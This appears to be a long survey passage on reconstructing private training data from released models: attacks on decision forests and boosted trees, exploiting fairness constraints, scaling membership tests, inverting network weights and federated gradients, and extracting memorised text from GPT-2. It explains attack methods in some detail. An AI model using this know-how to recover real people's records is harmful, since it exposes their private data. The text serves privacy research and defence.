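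In one of their examples, a table has four records and three fields. Field A runs from 10 to 15, field B is 0 or 1, and field C runs from 1 to 3. From the tree, the attacker can work out the following:

| Record | A | B | C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

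The measure of what remains unknown is entropy, written $H$. For equally likely values it is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. For a table of $n$ records and $d$ fields, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(\text{cell } i,k \text{ given the model})}{H(\text{cell } i,k \text{ without it})},$$

which is 1 if the model reveals nothing and 0 if it reveals everything. Field A of record 3 has gone from six possible values to two, so its term is $\log_2 2/\log_2 6$, or about 0.39. The average over all 12 cells is 0.74. The tree has removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty, yet it reveals field C of record 4 exactly, and the average hides this.

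Scoring each cell separately can also miss information. Suppose the first rule in a rule list, a model that applies rules in order, covers everyone who has both diabetes and high blood pressure. A patient covered by a later rule can't have both conditions but could still have either one, so the cell-by-cell measure shows no change even though only three of the four combinations remain. Ferry and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of such fields jointly. They also find that models built by exact search are often smaller and reveal less than equally accurate models built by the usual step-by-step shortcuts.

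*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes privacy as lasting only while the set of possible reconstructions remains large enough or uninformative. Even a large set can reveal Ana's diagnosis if all the tables in it give her the same one.

### Forests with noisy counts

Developers can add noise to the counts to satisfy differential privacy. Gorgé and colleagues attacked forests whose training algorithm chooses the tests at random, independently of the data, and adds noise to each leaf's counts. Their version of DRAFT assumes the attacker knows the privacy parameter ε. It treats the noise as another unknown and searches for the table that makes the published counts most likely.

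The table gives the percentage of cells that the attack got wrong for forests of 10 trees, each with up to five levels of tests, trained on 100 records.

| Dataset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 30 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 29 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Adult | 31 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Credit | 32 | 24 | 18 | 13 | 26 |

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that forests with meaningful differential privacy guarantees can still leak substantial parts of their training data. At ε = 5 on COMPAS, an error of 7 per cent against 21 per cent is a large gain. The gains are smaller at ε = 1, and much of them may come from general patterns, which differential privacy doesn't hide. An imputation baseline would show how much, but this study doesn't have one either.

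The error depends on the number of trees as well as on ε. On COMPAS at ε = 5, it was 18 per cent with one tree, 7 with 10 trees, 11 with 20 and 25 with 30. All the trees share one privacy budget, so each count in a larger forest needs more noise. The noise averages about 2 in either direction with 10 trees and about 6 with 30, while each leaf holds only about three records.

The large forests may also look safe because the solver had two hours per attempt, and larger forests are harder to solve. In some cases the attack did much worse than random guessing, with errors of up to 43 per cent, which suggests that the solver ran out of time before it found a good table. An attacker who let the solver run longer might do better.

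According to the paper's abstract, the only forests fully robust to the attack predict no better than a constant answer. The detailed results include a few exceptions, mostly forests with one tree or 30 trees, that resisted the attack and still predicted better than a constant answer. These comparisons measure accuracy on the 100 training records, so the forests may be less useful on new cases.

The attacker doesn't need to know how many records there are. Each tree's noisy counts add up to roughly the right total, and averaging these totals over the trees gives a better estimate. On COMPAS with 10 trees, using an estimate instead of the true number raised the error from 7 to 9 per cent at ε = 5 and from 16 to 20 per cent at ε = 1.

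### Boosted trees and continuous fields

Real tables have fields such as age and blood sugar, which can take many values. A tree's tests divide such a field into intervals, and more tests make the intervals narrower. An attacker can then place each record in an interval and guess the midpoint.

*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) attacks gradient-boosted trees, models whose trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Clinics train the model together through federated learning, and one of them is the attacker. Encrypting what the clinics send to the server doesn't prevent the attack, because every clinic receives the model in readable form.

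The usual software for boosted trees, XGBoost, works with two sums for each leaf instead of counts. $G$ adds up the gradients, which here are each patient's predicted probability minus the true outcome. $H$ (here not entropy) adds up the second derivatives of the error. In the first tree every patient has the same predicted probability, $b$, so each adds $b(1-b)$ to $H$. The number of patients in the leaf, $N$, and the number with outcome 1, $N_1$, are then

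$$N=\frac{H}{b(1-b)},\qquad N_1=Nb-G.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5, and a leaf for patients over 60 with a body-mass index above 29 has $H=1$ and $G=1$. The leaf must contain four patients, one of whom had outcome 1. The attacker writes down four rows with those age and body-mass index ranges, does the same for the first tree's other leaves, then uses a solver to fit the rows to each later tree, which narrows the ranges. Most of the success comes from the first tree. On stroke data, the later trees added an average of 7 percentage points.

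Di Gennaro and colleagues tested five federated systems. They counted a numerical value as correct if it was close enough, for example within about 4 years for age.

| Dataset | Values correct, all fields | Type of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke (5,110 patients) | 73 to 87% | Mostly categories |
| Pima diabetes (728 patients) | 54 to 73% | All numerical except the outcome |

The best result on the five most important fields of the stroke data was 95.6 per cent. The trees test important fields more often, so an attacker can tell from the model which columns of the reconstruction to trust.

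These percentages don't show how much came from the model, because the main results include no guessing baseline. Many fields in the stroke data are categories, such as whether a patient has heart disease, which anyone can often guess without the model. Fewer than 5 per cent of the patients had had a stroke, and the researchers added artificial patients to balance the data, so some reconstructed rows may not describe real people.

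### What a fairness guarantee reveals

A model can also restrict the possible values of a column it doesn't use to make predictions. A lender might train a model to approve men and women at the same rate. Training requires each applicant's sex, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input. Anyone who knows the rates are equal can rule out many combinations of values in the sex column.

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) uses a model's fairness condition to improve guesses about a whole hidden column. The attacker knows the rest of the training table and the model's prediction for each person. The attacker first guesses each hidden value with a classifier trained on other people's complete records, and records the classifier's confidence in each guess. The attacker then changes the guesses with the lowest confidence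 until the whole column satisfies the fairness condition.

Suppose the lender approved 50 of 100 applicants. The attacker guesses that 40 are women, of whom 10 got loans, and 60 are men, of whom 40 did. These guesses imply approval rates of 25 per cent for women and 67 per cent for men, so some must be wrong if the model approves men and women at the same rate. The attacker can equalise the rates by changing 20 guesses, relabelling approved "men" as women, declined "women" as men, or some of each. It changes the 20 of these guesses it is least confident about.

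In symbols, let $\hat s_i$ be the first guess for person $i$ (1 for a woman), $p_i$ the confidence in it, $\hat y_i$ the model's decision (1 for approval) and $u$ the largest difference that the fairness rule allows. The attacker looks for the corrected column $s$ that solves

$$\min_s\ \sum_i p_i\,|s_i-\hat s_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|\frac{\sum_i\hat y_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}-\frac{\sum_i\hat y_i}{N}\right|\le u,$$

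with the same condition for the men. There are $2^N$ possible columns, but only four kinds of change: man to woman or woman to man, among the approved or the declined. The solver only has to decide how many of each to make, which took less than a second on average.

The table shows the percentage of hidden values that the attacker got right when the model gave both groups nearly equal rates of positive predictions. In the last column, the attacker didn't know which fairness rule the developer had used and estimated it from the model's predictions on other people.

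| Data and hidden attribute | First guess | After correction | Rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 81.4 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Texas health cover, youngest quarter or not | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Texas income, white or not | 71.5 | 76.4 | 75.4 |

For the Texas income data, the gain is about 2,200 more correct answers among 45,000 people. Like attack X, this gives the attacker real information but doesn't show which people the attacker can be sure about. Another fairness rule, which equalises the rates only among people whose true outcome is positive, improved accuracy by less than half a point because it constrains fewer people.

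The gain probably doesn't depend on memorisation. The models were almost as fair to people outside the training set, so the same correction should work on those people's data too. Ferry and colleagues similarly argue that differential privacy can't stop the correction, because it relies only on statistics about groups. Keeping the fairness rule secret gives little protection, as the last column shows, and a developer may be unable to do so if the law sets the rule.

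An attacker who can ask about the fairness of many models learns much more. Some developers don't hold the protected attribute and send each candidate model to an auditor who does. Ferry and colleagues, in their later paper on interpretable models, describe two attacks, one by Hu and Lan and one by Hamman, Chen and Dutta, in which the developer recovers the protected attributes from the auditor's answers.

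Exact answers from an auditor can reveal the data in its table. Suppose the developer knows that the table has 40 women and 60 men, and submits a model that approves only one person. If the auditor reports an approval rate of 2.5 per cent for women and 0 for men, the developer learns that this person is a woman. If the model approves a larger group, the rates reveal how many women are in it, so a series of audits works like the counting questions that Dinur and Nissim used to rebuild a database. Hu and Lan's auditor reports only whether each model is fair, so the developer has to use a solver to combine the answers about many models.

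### What the data holder can withhold

The simplest defence against DRAFT is to remove the counts from a forest before releasing it and publish only the most common class in each leaf, as IBM's library for private forests does. But forests normally predict by averaging each class's share of the leaf across trees, which requires the counts. Without them, the trees can only vote, which may be less accurate, and auditors lose information they often need. Gorgé and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt by adding more unknowns to the program. Keeping the whole forest private and answering queries instead would also block DRAFT, but then outsiders could not inspect the model or run it on their own devices.

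For federated boosting, Di Gennaro and colleagues propose that the server send the clinics only the chosen test or the value of each leaf, and keep the two sums secret. They haven't tested this. A leaf's value is calculated from both sums, so it would still reveal something about them. The clinics would also no longer see why the server chose each test.

Adding noise to boosted trees made their predictions much worse. On the diabetes data, the unprotected model predicted who had diabetes with an AUC of 0.81. With a total ε of 25, the AUC fell to about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The attack still got 54 per cent of the values right, down from 73 per cent without noise.

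Other methods may lose less accuracy. *MammothDP* (2026) builds on S-BDT, a boosted-tree learner that it describes as balancing accuracy and privacy well even at ε of 0.1 or less. It also warns that the privacy guarantee covers only the finished model, so someone who can observe how long training takes may be able to infer whether a particular record was in the data.

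## From testing membership to recovering a set of records

The attacks on random forests and boosted trees rely on counts or sums stored in the model. A cruder attack needs only a membership test. The attacker lists every record that might be in the training set and tests each one. Success depends mainly on how many wrong records the list contains for each right one.

### Testing each version of a known record

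The list is shortest when the attacker knows everything about a person except one field. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, by Samuel Yeom and three co-authors, describes two attacks for this case. In the simpler one, the attacker picks one of the *m* possible values at random, fills in the missing field and tests the completed record for membership. If the record passes, the attacker answers with that value. Otherwise, the attacker gives no answer.

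Yeom and colleagues define the advantage of a membership test as the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. The advantage of an attribute attack is its success rate on training records minus its success rate on other people. They prove that

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{attribute}}=\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{membership}}.$$

For a gene with three variants, a test that flags 60 per cent of members and 30 per cent of non-members has an advantage of 0.3. An attack that uses this test to infer the variant has an advantage of only 0.1, because the attacker inserts the right variant a third of the time. Conversely, an attacker who can infer the variant can flag a record as a member whenever the inference is right, and this membership test has the same advantage as the inference attack.

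In the other attack, the attacker tests all *m* versions and answers with the most common value that passes. Yeom and colleagues tried this on 4,819 warfarin patients. When the model was badly overfitted, this attack inferred two genes better than the 2014 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues. None of the attacks worked well on Netflix data, where the hidden field was whether someone had rated a particular film.

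When an attacker tests a list of people, the results determine whose records the attacker can infer, because the attacker gives no answer for anyone whose versions all fail. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the clinic's 1,000 patients except who has diabetes. The attacker then has 2,000 versions to test, one true and one false for each patient. Jebreel and colleagues report that LiRA, a leading membership test, flagged 33.2 per cent of training records and 0.1 per cent of other records in Texas hospital data. At those rates, the attacker would flag 332 true versions and one false one.

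That estimate is too optimistic because each false version differs from a real training record in only one entry, and membership tests often wrongly classify close copies as members. For many patients, both the true and false versions would pass, and the attacker would have to compare their scores.

### Ten million candidates

An attacker who doesn't know any patients has to guess whole records. Salem and colleagues prove that any membership test can be turned into an attack that reconstructs one missing record, but the attack's advantage is the test's advantage divided by the number of possible records. With ten million possible records, even a perfect test guarantees an advantage of only one in ten million.

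*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, by Amnon Levi and Yuval Dagan, avoids this loss by having the attacker test every candidate and output all that pass. The game has four steps.

1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions, each with its own parameter, and a rule for drawing the parameter at random.
2. Nature draws the parameter. The attacker sees it and draws $N$ candidate records from the corresponding distribution.
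3. The challenger picks $n$ training records at random from the candidates, with repeats allowed, and trains the model on them.
4. The attacker receives the model, tests all $N$ candidates and outputs those that pass.

The test must have a recall of at least $q$, meaning that it flags at least $qn$ of the training records on average. Its false-positive rate must be at most $\beta$ for every candidate, not just on average across candidates.

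Let $\delta$ be the small failure probability the attacker will accept, much smaller than $q$. Levi and Dagan set $N=n^2/\delta$ and require $\beta$ to be about $\delta^2/n^2$. They prove that, except with probability proportional to $\delta$, every record in the output is a real training record, and that the expected number of records recovered is close to $qn$. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any test that meets the conditions.

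With $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, there are 10 million candidates, and the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100 million.

1. **Few collisions.** If the challenger picks the same candidate twice, the attacker can recover it only once. The probability that all the training records differ is at least $(1-n/N)^n\ge 1-n^2/N=1-\delta$, or 0.9 here. (The exact figure is about 0.95.)
2. **No false records.** The probability that at least one non-member passes is no greater than the sum of the candidates' separate probabilities of passing, a rule known as the union bound. That sum is at most $N\beta$, which is 10 million divided by 100 million, or 0.1.
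3. **Many true records.** If neither problem occurs, the attacker outputs every training record that the test flags. If either occurs, the proof cautiously assumes that the attacker loses all $n$ records. The expected number recovered is therefore at least $qn-2\delta n$.

A test with a recall of 50 per cent would recover at least 500 − 200 = 300 records on average. With a recall of 2 per cent, the same formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Setting $\delta$ to 0.001 would guarantee 18 records on average, but the list would grow to a billion candidates and the false-positive rate would have to be 1 in a trillion.

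Few attackers need an error-free list. An attacker who correctly flags 500 of the training records and accepts 95 per cent precision can tolerate 26 false ones. Among 10 million candidates, that is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 380,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000, which researchers often use to compare membership tests, would produce about 10,000 false records alongside at most 1,000 true ones.

### The rates that membership tests reach

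LiRA, short for likelihood-ratio attack, uses the target model's confidence in a record's true label to test whether the record was in its training set. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, rescales their confidence scores, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The attack flags the record as a training member if the target model's rescaled score is much more likely under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve.

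The table applies the LiRA rates that Jebreel and colleagues list to 10 million candidates, including 1,000 training records. This assumes that the rates, measured on one kind of data, also hold for the candidates.

| Data on which LiRA was measured | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True records in output | False records in output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 11.2% | 0.001% | 112 | 100 | 53% |
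| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 100 | 18% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.85% | 0.001% | about 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Texas hospital records | 33.2% | 0.1% | 332 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Shopping records | 4.1% | 0.1% | 41 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate here is a thousand times higher than the theorem requires. A newer test, RMIA, flagged between 0.06 and 3.5 per cent of members on five datasets with no false positives, but that doesn't prove its false-positive rate is zero. If all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 were non-members and the test flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000, which would add 500 false records to the output. To establish a rate of 1 in 100 million, researchers would need to test about 300 million non-members without an error.

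An attacker can choose a stricter threshold, but an outsider can set it only by experimenting on shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues, 2026) tested LiRA with thresholds set this way. The false-positive rates did not match their targets, and precision often fell well below the near-perfect values reported in earlier evaluations, especially when at most one candidate in ten was a member. The game with 10 million candidates has a much lower proportion of members, only one in 10,000. Standard measures against overfitting weakened the test further.

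They also found that which records were flagged varied greatly between training runs. Ranking the records by likelihood ratio gave more stable results, except at the very top of the ranking, where an attacker would look first. Because of this instability, a data holder can't find all the exposed people by attacking a single trial model. The instability also doesn't protect anyone whose record the released model exposes.

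### Every attribute multiplies the candidates

Domingo-Ferrer objects that testing every candidate soon becomes impossible, because the number of possible records is the product of the number of values in each column. If the clinic's table allows 100 ages, 50 postcodes, 20 counts of medicines, and two values each for diabetes and readmission, there are 400,000 possible records, and every further yes/no column doubles that number.

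The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate at which an attacker should expect one false record in the output.

| What the attacker is missing | Candidates | Rate that gives one false record |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, for 1,000 known patients | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Diabetes, medicines and readmission, for 1,000 known patients | 80,000 | 1 in 79,000 |
| Whole records | 400,000 | about 1 in 400,000 |
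| Whole records with ten more yes/no columns | 410 million | 1 in 410 million |
| Whole records with 64 more yes/no columns | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 in 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The objection is decisive when the attacker has to recover a wide table without prior knowledge of its records. Domingo-Ferrer compares finding a record that contains 64 bits of information to guessing a random 64-bit encryption key. Trying every possibility would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second. The objection is much weaker when the attacker already has a list of people and wants to fill in one column, because the known attributes rule out almost every candidate.

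An attacker can also shorten the list by testing only plausible records. For example, someone attacking a language model can have it generate the candidates, then use the membership test to filter them. Domingo-Ferrer replies that the most common combinations are also the least revealing. An attacker who tested only typical patients would never try an unusual record like Dev's.

The amount of computation per test also matters. The full form of LiRA needs shadow models trained on the candidate. If each shadow model has 1,000 training records, it takes 10,000 models to include each of 10 million candidates once, and the test needs each candidate in many models. A form that takes less computation uses only models trained without the candidate, so the attacker can use the same few hundred models for nearly every candidate. The main remaining work is then running millions of queries.

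### Testing one candidate per category

Levi and Dagan answer the objection with a data distribution that lets the attacker work out which candidates to test. Each record is a row of $d$ entries, each plus or minus. The possible records fall into $N=n^2/\delta$ categories, so the number of categories grows only polynomially with the training set size $n$, while the number of records in each category grows exponentially with $d$.

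For each category, the attacker randomly divides the columns into $d^{1/4}$ blocks. Within each block, all of a record's entries have the same sign. With 10,000 columns, there are ten blocks of about 1,000 columns each, and $2^{10}-2=1{,}022$ possible records, because the construction leaves out the two records that have the same sign in every block. The attacker also fixes the signs of a few columns in advance so that the average over all categories comes out as intended.

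The attacker computes a candidate training record from the model's parameters instead of testing all 1,022 possibilities. For each block, they take a weighted sum of the parameters and read the block as plus if the sum is positive and minus if it is negative. The ten signs give one complete candidate, which the attacker then tests. With 100 million columns, each category would contain about 10<sup>30</sup> possible records, but the attacker would still need only one test per category.

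A model that averages its training records shows why this works. Each record shifts the average slightly towards itself, and within one of its blocks it shifts all 1,000 columns in the same direction. Records from other categories have blocks in different places, so their shifts within this block go in different directions and mostly cancel out.

The construction makes strong assumptions beyond a manageable number of categories. For each category, the attacker must be able to compute from the model one candidate that exactly matches the training record in that category. The test scores of records outside the training set must rarely differ much from their category's average, and the category averages must be close to the overall average.

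Levi and Dagan argue that natural data have a similar structure, since one could sort all possible images by short descriptions such as "plumber eating spaghetti". That makes it plausible that there are few enough categories, but it doesn't give the attacker a way to decode them. Knowing that a photograph shows a plumber eating spaghetti doesn't help the attacker recover its pixels from a model's weights. Researchers still don't know when natural data have the required structure.

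### Accurate learners and data designed by the attacker

The construction leads to a result about stochastic convex optimisation. This is the problem of choosing a model's parameters to minimise its average loss over a population, given only a sample, when the loss function has no misleading low points away from the best answer. Levi and Dagan use a simple case in which the model estimates the direction of the population's average record. They call a learning algorithm an ε-learner if its loss comes within ε of the best possible on every distribution. (This ε has nothing to do with differential privacy.)

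According to the theorem, for every ε-learner there is some distribution on which a polynomial-time attacker can very probably recover a constant fraction of the training records exactly, with no false ones. The proof builds on earlier work by Idan Attias and colleagues, who showed that such a learner's parameters must be measurably closer to its training records than to new ones. A learner that has to be accurate on every distribution can't have the answer built in, so it has to get it from its training records.

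The attacker picks the distribution after seeing the learner. Levi and Dagan prove that the attacker needs this freedom, but the proof covers only training sets more than 100,000 times larger than their theorem allows. For any distribution known in advance, a developer can compute the best parameters without using any private records. The developer then releases these parameters if the average of the training records is close to the distribution's mean, and trains as usual otherwise. This learner remains accurate on every distribution, but on the known one its parameters reveal nothing about the training records except that they passed the check.

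The theorem therefore doesn't show that the clinic's model exposes its patients, because no attacker designed their data. It also requires records far larger than any real ones. The number of columns must grow at least as fast as $n^8$, which for 1,000 records means about 10<sup>24</sup> columns, ignoring constants and logarithms. The attacker can estimate the distribution's parameter from fresh samples instead of knowing it exactly, but at this size would need more than a trillion samples.

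A more basic doubt is that the theorem, with its current constants, may not apply to any learner. It allows at most $1/(13{,}824\,\varepsilon^2)$ training records, so a learner with 1,000 records would have to come within 0.00027 of the best possible loss. The average of 1,000 such records typically differs from the true average by about 0.03, but the true average, which the learner has to detect, has a length of at most about 0.003. It is hard to see how any learner could be that accurate with so few records. The general reduction doesn't depend on these constants.

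On ordinary data, the general reduction recovers only records that were already on the attacker's list. If the list contains the full records of real people, the attacker learns only which of them were in the training set. To learn what the records contain, the attacker has to list invented combinations of values, and the number of candidates becomes the obstacle.

However, a training set may not be safe even when membership inference attacks on it fail. Salem and colleagues prove that a model can resist membership inference on average and still let someone who knows all but one of the training records reconstruct the remaining one.

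## Extracting whole records from neural networks and language models

An attacker can't test every candidate for a long record because the number of candidates grows too fast with the record's length. Some attackers instead compute whole records from a classifier's weights or from gradients, or get a language model to generate them. They may know nothing about the people beforehand, whereas an attacker who infers attributes must already have most of each person's record. However, attackers who extract whole records have little control over whose they get.

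### Recovering training images from a classifier's weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of training images from little more than a neural network's weights. The attack exploits the effects of continuing to train the network after it classifies every record correctly.

Write a record's label as $y=1$ or $y=-1$, and the network's output as $\Phi(\theta;x)$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $x$ is the record. The product $y\Phi$ is large when the network is right and confident. Each record's influence on a training step shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-y\Phi}$, so a record with a product of 5 has about 150 times the influence of a record with a product of 10. As the outputs grow, the only records that still matter are the ones closest to the boundary between the classes, which share the smallest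 value of $y\Phi$. These are the margin records. After long enough training, and apart from their overall scale, the weights satisfy the stationarity equation

$$\theta=c_1y_1\,g(x_1)+c_2y_2\,g(x_2)+\dots+c_ny_n\,g(x_n),\qquad c_i\ge 0.$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the gradient of the output for record $i$, which measures how that output responds to a small change in each weight. The coefficient $c_i$ is zero for every record off the margin. The theory assumes infinitely small training steps and a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

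The attacker has $\theta$ and can compute the gradient for any input, so only the records and their coefficients are unknown. The sum contains a term for every margin record, so an attacker looking for inputs whose weighted gradients add up to $\theta$ has to find all these records together. The equation also has one component for each network weight. In the experiment on colour photographs, a network with about 4.1 million weights learned from 500 photographs of 3,072 values each, or about 1.5 million unknowns.

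The search has three steps.

1. Start with at least twice as many random candidates as there are training records, half with each label, and give each a coefficient.
2. Adjust the candidates and coefficients until the sum is as close as possible to $\theta$. Penalise negative coefficients and impossible pixel values.
3. Discard candidates whose coefficients are close to zero, along with near-duplicates.

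On a toy dataset of 20 points in a plane, this recovered all 20, with slight errors. Model inversion found seven.

For the image tests, Haim and colleagues trained one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to tell animals from vehicles, using 500 images each. The networks classified 88.0 and 77.6 per cent of new images correctly. The best reconstructions were slightly noisy copies of particular training images. To find them, the researchers ran the search 100 times for each network, which produced 100,000 candidates for 500 images, and compared the candidates with the training images. A real attacker can't make that comparison, and Wen and colleagues exclude it from their definition of reconstruction.

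Nearly all the good reconstructions were of margin records, as the theory predicts. Larger training sets made the attack harder. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* extends the attack to classifiers with more than two classes, where it again recovers the records closest to a decision boundary. At the clinic, these would tend to be patients whose outcomes fit the general pattern poorly, such as Dev.

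### Different training sets, same weights

Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their search found real images, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that the equation has infinitely many solutions if the attacker knows nothing about what the data look like.

Their proof concerns ReLU networks, the type Haim and colleagues attacked. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Among records that switch on the same neurons, the gradient therefore changes in a straight line too, so different sets of records can produce the same summed gradient.

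Suppose Ana (71, six medicines) and Ben (68, five medicines) are margin records that have equal coefficients, activate the same neurons and match in every other entry. The attacker can replace them with one patient aged 69.5 who takes 5.5 medicines and has their combined coefficient, without changing the sum. The attacker can also split a 70-year-old into a 60-year-old and an 80-year-old with half the coefficient each, provided that both activate the same neurons as the original. If the training records leave some direction unused, for example because one pixel is black in every image, a two-layer network is consistent with training sets arbitrarily far from the real one.

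Other types of neuron can rule out these alternatives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. If the power is one, the stationarity equation determines only a weighted sum of the records, and if it is two, only weighted sums of products of their entries. If the power is three or more, the equation can determine every margin record exactly.

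With cubing neurons, this result requires a network with at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for data with $d$ columns, which is 210 for a table with 20 columns and 307,720 for a digit image with 784 pixels. The proof also requires the records to be linearly independent, so there can't be more records than columns. The two papers are consistent because a ReLU network behaves like the power-of-one case wherever the same neurons stay on.

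Refael and colleagues also tested the search by training a network on 500 random points, all at distance 1 from the origin, and starting the search at various other distances. Every search ended with an error between 330 and 332, where an exact solution would give zero. But the further the starting distance was from the true one, the worse the reconstructions were, so an attacker could not have told good reconstructions from bad ones by the final error alone.

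In another test, they added a constant to every pixel value before training, without telling the attacker. The attack recovered vague traces of a few photographs when the shift was 0.5, and nothing recognisable when it was 5. They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to work it out from the model.

The proof offers data holders limited reassurance, because attackers nearly always know something about the data, such as that the number of medicines a patient takes must be a whole number. In a table of yes/no fields, merging two different patients produces fractions, and splitting one patient produces values below 0 or above 1, so neither step alone gives a possible table, but the two together can. If one patient has only diabetes and another has only high blood pressure, the attacker can merge them and then split the result into a patient with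 both conditions and a patient with neither. When all four patients activate the same neurons and the coefficients are equal, the weights fit both versions. The attacker then learns that one of the two patients has diabetes, but not which.

The papers also differ on how longer training affects reconstruction. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that closer convergence leaves more room for false solutions. Both may be right, since the attacker in Haim and colleagues' work started at the correct scale and knew the range of pixel values.

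### Gradients from one record and from many

In federated learning, the attacker may be the server that collects the clinics' gradients. If a clinic computes its gradient from a single record, the server often needs only division. Suppose every neuron $j$ in the network's first layer multiplies each field of the record $x$ by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant $b_j$. The gradients of the training error $L$ are then

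$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\delta_j\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}=\delta_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's list of weights and $\delta_j$ measures how the error responds to that neuron. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the whole record. If the server receives −1.2 for age, 0 for medicines, −0.05 for diabetes and −0.05 for the constant, the patient is 24, takes no medicines and has diabetes, so Dev's record is exposed.

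With a larger batch (the group of records used to compute one gradient), the server receives only sums. Suppose $\delta_j$ is −0.02 for Ana and −0.05 for Dev. The same division now gives a patient aged 37.4 who takes 1.7 medicines, and no such patient exists. But the diabetes entry comes out as exactly 1. Ana and Dev were both readmitted, so their values of $\delta_j$ have the same sign and the result is an average of their entries with positive weights, which can equal 1 only if both have diabetes. The server has therefore inferred the sensitive attribute for both people without extracting either record.

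A neuron that responds to Dev and not to Ana would still reveal Dev's entire record. In an ordinary network with a large batch, most neurons respond to many records, so attackers fall back on gradient-matching searches such as Deep-Leakage. Each extra record adds unknowns to the search, but the number of gradient entries stays the same. Shen and colleagues note that later versions of the attack compensate by using other information, such as labels inferred from the gradient or knowledge of what natural images look like.

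A malicious server chooses the weights that the clinics receive, so it can create the neurons it needs rather than rely on chance. For example, it could set up four neurons that respond only to patients above a certain age.

| Neuron responds to patients over | Patients in its gradient |
|---|---|
| 20 | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev |
| 26 | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| 50 | Ana, Ben |
| 70 | Ana |

If the rest of the network treats the four neurons alike, subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only Dev's contribution, and division gives Dev's record. The other differences reveal Carla's and Ben's records, and the last neuron's gradient reveals Ana's. With more neurons, the server can use narrower age bands and separate larger batches, though two patients in the same band remain mixed. The server can also choose weights that make one record's gradient so large that it dominates the others.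 A clinic that inspected the model might notice such weights, but clinics that trust the server have little reason to look.

A model that keeps learning from new records can leak them even if its gradients are hidden. Updates-Leak describes an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after an update. The attacker trains many shadow models to imitate the update and uses them to learn how to reconstruct the new records from the change in outputs.

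### Generating, ranking and verifying text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It generates text by repeating this prediction, and sometimes the output copies something in the training data.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They used GPT-2 to generate a large amount of text, ranked it by how likely it was to be memorised, and checked the top candidates. The ranking compared each passage's probability under GPT-2 with its probability under another model, because common phrases are likely under any good language model. A passage that is far more likely under GPT-2 may come from its training data.

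The researchers used 18 combinations of generating and ranking methods to select 1,800 GPT-2 outputs, then searched the web for them. OpenAI helped to confirm that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. The best combination produced exact copies 67 per cent of the time. One output contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, since its error on training text was only about 10 per cent lower than on new text.

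The attack behind the untargeted reconstruction game had high precision and tiny recall. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of GPT-2's training data verified as extracted at about 0.00001 per cent. Other researchers had found that many models could reproduce roughly 1 per cent of their training data, but they tested this by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produced the rest. Nasr and colleagues call this "discoverable memorisation" and reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that an attacker can obtain without access to the training set.

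They found that the gap came mostly from verification, because the earlier attack had probably produced far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand. They therefore generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training sets and automatically searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. In news articles written after the training data, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

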